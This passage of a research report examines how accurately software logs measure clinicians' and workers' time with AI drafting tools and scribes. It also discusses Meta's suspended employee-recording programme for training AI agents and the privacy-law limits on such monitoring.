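The errors go in both directions, so no general correction works for them. Logs are better at showing when something happened. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compares log times with observers' times in 101 visits. The average difference was a minute or less for events such as checking in a patient or logging into the record.

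Sinha and colleagues studied clinicians in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford using videos of their sessions in the medical record. The hospital already made these videos for technical support and kept them for 14 days. The researchers watched recordings from 31 clinicians covering 91 clinician-days, 45 of which included a scheduled shift in the unit. A second person independently reviewed 20% of the recordings. Reviewing recordings probably affected behaviour less than an observer in the room would have, but the ethics board had waived the requirement for the clinicians' consent.

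The one-minute cut-off did badly in this unit. On at least a quarter of the days, the log showed no active minutes. Across all the days, each additional active minute in the log went with 1.9 additional minutes in the recordings. The time between login and logout tracked the observed active time more closely, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for the cut-off.

That result depends on how the observers defined activity. They counted a clinician as inactive only if the pause lasted until the system locked the screen, which took between 5 and 15 minutes. If someone left for four minutes and came back, the absence counted as active time. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the observed 47 minutes may therefore be too high. The definition also made active time similar to login time.

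Other observers have used much shorter limits. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, a study at the US Veterans Health Administration, the observer counted a pause after three seconds without activity on the screen. Because observers also need cut-offs, how accurate a log looks can depend on which observer's definition it is checked against.

### Replies drafted by AI

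Patients in many health systems can message their doctors through the electronic health record, and AI can now draft the replies. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this tool at the University of California San Diego in 2023. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 received the drafts immediately and 27 three weeks later, by random assignment. The comparison group was 70 physicians in the same departments who did not take part.

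The researchers split the time for each reply at a click. Reading ran from when the physician last selected the message to when they began a reply, either from the draft or from a blank page. Replying ran from that click until they sent the message. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts had these effects:

| | Change with AI drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
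| Reply time | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Before the drafts arrived, the first group had median times of 26 seconds for reading and 70 seconds for replying. The changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying, based on those medians. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that reading took longer because physicians now had two texts to read and may have been checking the draft for invented statements.

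The click that selects a draft does not fully separate checking from writing, because a physician might read the draft before the click, which counts as reading, or check it afterward while editing, which counts as replying. If reply time is unchanged, physicians could therefore still be typing less and checking more.

A later study in the Netherlands found a similar shift. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 2024. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and clinicians chose whether to start from them. The researchers measured how many of a draft's words remained in the sent message.

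| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median reading | Median writing | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft but kept little of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from the draft and kept a larger part | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but only a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of it (at least a 10% match in wording). A count of clicks on "start with draft" would greatly overstate how much of the writing they had handed over. When the draft was useful, clinicians read for longer and wrote for less time, and the total time did not differ significantly. They also sent longer messages, with a median of 54 words compared with 34 when they started from a blank page.

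These groups are hard to compare, because clinicians may have used drafts for the messages that were easiest to answer. To remove interruptions, the researchers also left out the 4% of messages with reading times over ten minutes and the 4% with writing times over six minutes. This may also have removed cases in which a clinician carefully checked a difficult draft against the patient's history.

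*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. The logs gave inconsistent evidence of time savings, though many clinicians felt the drafts made their work easier. The models have improved since these studies, so the results are a poor guide to how useful drafts are today.

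### Notes drafted from the conversation

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the medical note. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* summarises a randomised trial of two scribes, DAX and Nabla. Both improved clinicians' scores on a workplace well-being questionnaire, by 2.83 and 2.69 points, and DAX also reduced how demanding they found their tasks. These results are based on clinicians' own ratings rather than measurements of time.

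Larger studies have measured time in the record but did not assign scribes at random. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes one by Rotenstein and colleagues at five US academic institutions. It followed 8,581 clinicians and compared changes in record use between the 1,809 who adopted a scribe and those who did not. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall. If both estimates were exact, 2.6 of the minutes saved on documentation would have gone to other work in the record, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to establish this.

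The comparison group can greatly change the estimated time saved in such studies. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports on a study of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for physicians without a scribe over the same period. The scribe can therefore account for only about 12 seconds of the 30-second drop among its users.

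Results also vary with the setting. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which covers 10,336 emergency visits, reports 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per visit with a scribe, after adjusting for differences between patients and visits. The figure includes only documentation during the shift, so it does not show whether physicians also saved time on any notes they finished at home.

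In a simulation of primary care visits, the label "documentation" covered only part of the work that a note required. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the AI's notes, and visits were not significantly shorter. The drop of more than two thirds in documentation therefore overstates how much work the scribe removed.

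### Errors that stay in a signed note

Scribes can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent something. Suppose a patient mentions that her sister is allergic to penicillin, and the scribe writes that the patient is. The clinician reads the draft for 40 seconds, corrects a spelling mistake and signs it. The log shows a draft, a short delay, an edit and a signature, just as it would if the note were correct.

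The amount of editing doesn't reveal the error either, since a clinician may keep nearly all of a draft with or without checking it. A small edit can also matter more than a large one, because adding "not" can reverse the advice in a message.

Tai-Seale and colleagues describe a more substantial correction. A draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray, which went beyond the advice the AI was supposed to give. The physician instead recommended that the patient come in for an examination first. Comparing the draft with the reply shows this correction but not the errors that physicians missed. One participant worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

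The message itself is no better as evidence. In San Diego, when a reply was based on a draft, the software by default added a line saying that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. A patient would see the same line whether the doctor had checked every fact or barely read the draft.

To find missed errors, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the conversations, or plant errors in drafts and count how many of them clinicians correct, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their coding experiment. Both methods require more than a log, and recordings of medical conversations are among the most private material a researcher could collect.

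### Testing the log with and without AI

An error in a log barely affects a comparison if it is the same for both groups. If a log misses a fifth of everyone's working time, it still shows the correct percentage difference between people with AI and people without it. But AI can change the error by replacing typing, which leaves many log entries, with reading, which leaves few. Many of the studies in the 2022 review warned that logs may undercount record use, for example when someone reads without clicking.

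Suppose a clinician spends four minutes typing a note without stopping. With a scribe, she instead spends three minutes reading the draft, without touching the mouse or keyboard, and then signs it. She has saved one minute, but a measure with a five-second inactivity cut-off would show a saving of nearly four, because it would count all the typing and almost none of the reading. The San Diego study avoided this problem by measuring the whole time from one click to the next.

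The same bias could affect studies of coding agents, whose users also type less and read more. METR, for instance, uses ten-minute windows and counts a person as active only when they send a message. Researchers could record the screen for a sample of sessions, as Sinha and colleagues did, and compare the recorded time with the logged time. They would need to do this separately for work with and without AI, since a correction calculated from one might be wrong for the other. They should also report results for several cut-offs to show whether the conclusion depends on which one they choose.

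Software can reduce the amount of video that people have to watch. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision* (2025) presents a model that labels recordings of clinicians' screens. On 86 minutes of real recordings, in which the recording software had hidden other applications to protect privacy, the model classified time by task with 94% accuracy. It measured active time less accurately when clinicians were writing notes, when little on the screen changes. People would therefore still have to check recordings of note-writing, which is the work that AI scribes are meant to reduce.

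## Recording employees at Meta and the limits set by privacy law

US hospitals must log who opens a patient's record, but most employers can choose how closely to record their staff. In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' computer activity in detail to train AI agents. It suspended the programme two months later, after sensitive employee data became readable across the company.

### What Meta recorded

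According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. The purpose, according to a memo to staff, was to improve Meta's models where they struggle to use a computer as people do, for example when choosing from dropdown menus. In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a larger aim, in which agents would do most of the work, people would direct and review them, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". These corrections are among the hardest things to identify in a screen recording.

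Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported in May that the software covered more than 200 applications and websites. RTÉ names Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack among them. Gmail was also on the list. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Bosworth advising worried staff not to check personal email on a work computer. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could opt out on a company laptop.

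One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse MCI's log files and concluded that the software also had access to code changes, web addresses visited, copied text and the times computers went to sleep. She wrote that so much data could produce "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Other employees replicated the analysis, according to Paul and Sterling. A Meta spokesperson called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the claims.

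### Meta's reasons and employees' objections

Meta faced a shortage of data because the web contains huge amounts of text and code but few records of people doing office work click by click. Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, said in 2024 that no "pool of really valuable agent data" was readily available. Recordings of normal work also contain interruptions and mistakes that a staged task may lack.

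In May, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave staff another reason for the recording. He argued that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire, according to Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool*. This does not fit well with the purpose in the memo, since contractors can use a dropdown menu as well as Meta's engineers can. Skilled staff are worth recording mainly for their judgement, such as knowing which figure to check or which document to open next. A model would need some of the on-screen content to learn that.

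Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. They also asked about users' personal information and about their own health and financial data. Some thought they were training their replacements, at a time when Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce. Others complained that the software drained laptop batteries and that some people working from home used up a month's internet allowance within days.

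More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). One critic told the BBC that many colleagues supported improving Meta's AI but disliked how the company had introduced the tracking (GMX, 2026).

### From half-hour pauses to suspension

In early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes, after which it resumed automatically. The heise online article *After protests* reports that staff could also apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive content, feared bandwidth problems at home or had limited access to power while travelling for work. Meta also said that it would summarise what people did instead of recording the exact words they typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

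On 22 June Meta confirmed that it had suspended the programme. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a security notice about 45,000 database tables that anyone in the company could open. The tables included full prompts, private conversations, and "people and performance data", although Zuckerberg had assured staff in May that the system stripped out content "as much as is possible". Meta reported no sign that employees had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

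Bosworth later said a researcher had put a transformed version of the data in the wrong place, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. In the same interview, he described the pause available to employees as "infinite", which contradicts the memo's 30 minutes unless employees could pause the recording again each time it resumed.

By mid-September Meta had neither restarted the programme nor cancelled it. The company indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. It had not explained how it used the data it already held or whether it had trained any models on them.

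### Why removing names is not enough

Meta told employees that it "dissociated" the recordings from identifying information and so could not look up or delete one person's data. This makes it harder for a colleague to search for someone by name, but the recordings still show any identifying details that were on the screen, and an employee who later objects cannot have her recordings removed.

Names are harder to remove from a screen recording than from a table of survey answers, where researchers can delete the column of names. In a recording, a name might appear in an email greeting, a file path or a login box, perhaps for half a second. Software can find most credit card numbers because they follow a standard format. It has more trouble with health details, such as a colleague's chat message saying that her biopsy results are back, because they have no standard format.

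Meta acknowledged that MCI would capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere in the world. Someone in Dublin who wrote to a colleague in California may never have agreed to the recording and could not pause it.

Keystroke timing can identify a person even when the typed text has been removed. A log with exact times shows how long someone holds each key and how long they take to reach the next. These habits are distinctive enough that some security systems use them to check who is typing. If a company has a named sample of an employee's typing, it can search for the same rhythm in logs without names. Rounding the times reduces this risk but also removes short hesitations that a researcher might want to study.

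The work itself can also help identify the person recorded. If only one analyst in a company maintains the script that leaves out refunds, a recording of someone editing that script almost certainly shows her. Similarly, Anthropic's outside privacy researchers could link one group of conversations to an open-source project.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A recording without a name can therefore still be personal data if other clues make the person identifiable.

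### When a trace gets a second use

Meta promised to use the recordings only to train models and never to assess performance. No report shows that it broke this promise. But once the tables were open to the whole company, a manager could have looked up private conversations without any change in policy.

A company can also decide later to use a recording for a different purpose. Suppose the analyst's employer records her seven-minute episode to train an agent, and a year later uses the recording to help decide whom to lay off. A manager might notice that she answered email for two minutes while the agent ran, then accepted its final version after checking one total for 30 seconds. The manager might miss that she had caught the agent subtracting refunds twice, because recognising the error requires knowing what the total should have been.

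Labels that are good enough for research or training may be far too unreliable for judging an individual employee. If a model sometimes labels waiting as reviewing and sometimes reviewing as waiting, the errors may largely cancel over thousands of recordings, but not for one employee, who could lose her job because of them. She also had no reason to explain a long pause or note a phone call when the employer made the recording.

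Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally cannot reuse it for an incompatible one. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that Meta employees' messages exist for work communication and that feeding them into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. The regulation allows some reuse of data for scientific research, with safeguards, but this does not let an employer use data from a research project in appraisals.

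In the United States, employees often have little protection beyond the company's promise about how it will use the recordings. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, points out that employers have long used computer logs and screenshots to look for misconduct. Recordings that a company has kept can also become evidence in a lawsuit, whatever their original purpose.

### The French fine over missing keystrokes

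In December 2024 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff excessively. The company had installed software on some employees' computers to oversee work from home. If an employee didn't press a key or move the mouse for a set period of three to 15 minutes, the software recorded the time as inactive. The company could deduct this time from her pay if she did not justify it or make it up. The software also took regular screenshots. The company also filmed employees continuously, with sound.

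Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for processing employees' data. It may rely on a legitimate interest, such as measuring working hours, but only if the processing is necessary for that interest and does not override the employees' rights. A measure that does not achieve its purpose cannot be necessary. An effective measure may still be unlawful if a less intrusive one would suffice, or if the intrusion is out of proportion to the benefit.

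The CNIL found that the inactivity measure did not reliably count working hours, because people also work without touching their computers, for example in meetings or on the phone. The screenshots could capture private emails, chats and passwords. The CNIL considered the monitoring a disproportionate intrusion and found that the company had no legal basis for it.

Suppose the software counts any gap in activity longer than five minutes as inactive time. An employee spends 20 minutes on the phone with a client, ten minutes reading a printed lease and eight minutes watching an agent compare two contracts. The software records 38 minutes of inactivity, although she was working the whole time. It records none for a colleague who watches a film and moves the mouse every four minutes. Researchers face the same difficulty when they choose a cut-off for hospital logs, but here the employee could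 lose pay because of it.

The CNIL also found faults unrelated to the accuracy of the measure. The company had not informed employees properly or assessed the privacy risks in advance. It had also let several people share an administrator account, which makes it hard to trace who has looked at a screenshot. The CNIL considered the company's small size when setting the fine.

The decision does not outlaw every recording of work. A researcher who records twenty volunteers for a week to study how they check an AI agent's work has a different purpose and can protect them much better. For a programme like Meta's, a regulator would ask why the company needed to record everyone's real work when it could have recorded volunteers or paid people to perform tasks. Meta might answer that staged tasks make poor training data, but it would have to show that the better data justified recording so many people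 so closely.

Meta did not install MCI on the computers of its European staff. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit such monitoring. Italy explicitly bans electronic monitoring to track productivity. German courts have allowed keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". But the company had already told staff that the tool would capture their messages to US colleagues, so the dispute is over whether that capture is incidental.

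### What British and American law require

In 2023, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on monitoring workers. Employers must have a clear purpose and a legal basis, tell workers what they are monitoring and why, and use the least intrusive means that will work. They must first assess the risks of any monitoring that is likely to seriously threaten workers' rights, and the guidance gives keystroke monitoring as an example. Workers can normally ask for a copy of their data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since given organisations more freedom to make important decisions by software alone, but people must still be able to challenge those decisions and have a human review them.

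The United States has no general federal limit on monitoring workers. Ajunwa told Reuters that state laws at most require employers to tell workers in broad terms that they are being monitored. This is an accurate description of the laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it.

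California, where Meta has its headquarters, goes further. Since 2023 its privacy law has given employees of larger businesses the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, with exceptions. These businesses may collect only the data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for their purpose. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, they must also carry out a risk assessment before using software to infer someone's performance at work from systematic observation. From January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring, pay or dismissal must notify the people affected and, in some cases, let them opt out.

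### What each safeguard costs in evidence

Every common safeguard removes something that a researcher might need:

| Safeguard | What it does for the person | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Lets her refuse | People who refuse, who may work differently |
| Pausing | Keeps out private moments she can foresee | Sensitive work, and anything else she does during the pause |
| Redaction | Hides passwords, names and messages | Evidence of what she read or compared |
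| On-device labelling | Keeps the raw recording on her computer | The chance to check or change the labels |
| Short retention | Limits later leaks and reuse | The chance to apply a new codebook |
| Aggregate release | Shows only group totals | Rare practices and the details of single sessions |

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and an employee who depends on her employer for a salary may not feel free to refuse. European and British regulators therefore regard consent as a poor legal basis for most monitoring at work. METR's developers were freer to refuse, because they could turn down the trial without risking their jobs. If Meta makes its programme optional, employees may still worry that managers will notice who has declined. It would help if an outside body collected employees' responses and kept them from managers.

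Pausing the recording protects private information only when employees can anticipate that it will appear. An analyst can pause before she books a medical appointment, but she can't predict when a colleague's message about a biopsy will appear on her screen. The pause also expires after 30 minutes, so if a confidential task takes 45 minutes and she forgets to renew it, the software records the last 15.

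Redaction can remove the evidence that someone checked the work. If the software blurs all the figures in the sales script episode, a coder can see that the analyst opened last month's report but not whether she compared the right numbers. Meta's plan to summarise what people typed could also remove useful evidence, because the exact wording of a prompt shows how much the person left to the agent.

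On-device labelling gives stronger protection. A program on the analyst's computer would turn the recording into entries such as "reviewing, 80 seconds", send only those, and delete the video. But if she spent half of those 80 seconds waiting, nobody could find that out later. As a compromise, researchers could ask some participants for separate permission to keep a few short passages of video, have two people code them independently, and delete them after a fixed period. If that period is as short as the 14 days at Stanford's children's hospital, they would have to finish their codebook before they start recording.

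Releasing only aggregate data protects people after someone has collected and processed the raw data, so it would not have prevented Meta's leak. It also makes classification errors hard to find, as with Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions.

### Who is missing from the recordings

People don't pause or refuse at random. Suppose a team works 100 hours, of which 20 involve sensitive data. They spend 30% of the sensitive hours checking an agent's output, but only 10% of the others. The true share of time spent checking is

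0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

If everyone pauses the recording for all the sensitive work, the researchers find 10%. If they pause for half of it, the researchers have 90 hours, including 11 hours of checking, and find 12.2%. In general, if *p* is the share of hours missing, the error is

error = *p* × (share in recorded hours − share in missing hours)

This formula does not include sample size, so a company that recorded 100,000 hours with the same pattern of pauses would get the same wrong answer with a much smaller margin of error.

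Researchers can put bounds on the error if the software logs how long each pause lasts. If they know that 20% of the hours are missing, they can calculate that the true share of time spent checking is between 8%, if people did no checking in those hours, and 28%, if they did nothing else. The range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing what people did during the pauses.

Weighting can sometimes give a better estimate. If the team records half of its sensitive work, researchers can count each of those ten hours twice and recover the true figure of 14%, provided the recorded half resembles the missing half. The two halves may differ if people pause recording for the most delicate cases, which they probably check most carefully. Weighting also requires knowing how much of the missing time was sensitive, so people would have to give a broad reason for each pause.

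Refusals cause the same problem, except that they remove people from the data rather than hours. Most of the Edmonton nurses, for example, declined to be observed. At Meta, some employees repeatedly ignored the software's request for consent, and others found ways to disable the software in their device settings. If these employees also trusted AI less, they may have checked its work more closely than the colleagues who were recorded.

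Meta staff could apply to leave the programme if they handled sensitive material, had slow internet connections or had little access to electricity. These exemptions would also have left the recordings with a larger share of routine work done at desks with fast connections.

This matters for training as well as for research. In the interview about the misplaced data, Bosworth said that MCI had gathered too much of the same thing and that variety was far more valuable than volume. He gave this as the reason for letting more people opt out, while the June memo had cited employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control. Meta would lose little from having fewer recordings if the missing ones were near-duplicates, but exemptions for sensitive work remove some of the less common tasks and leave most of the duplicates in place.
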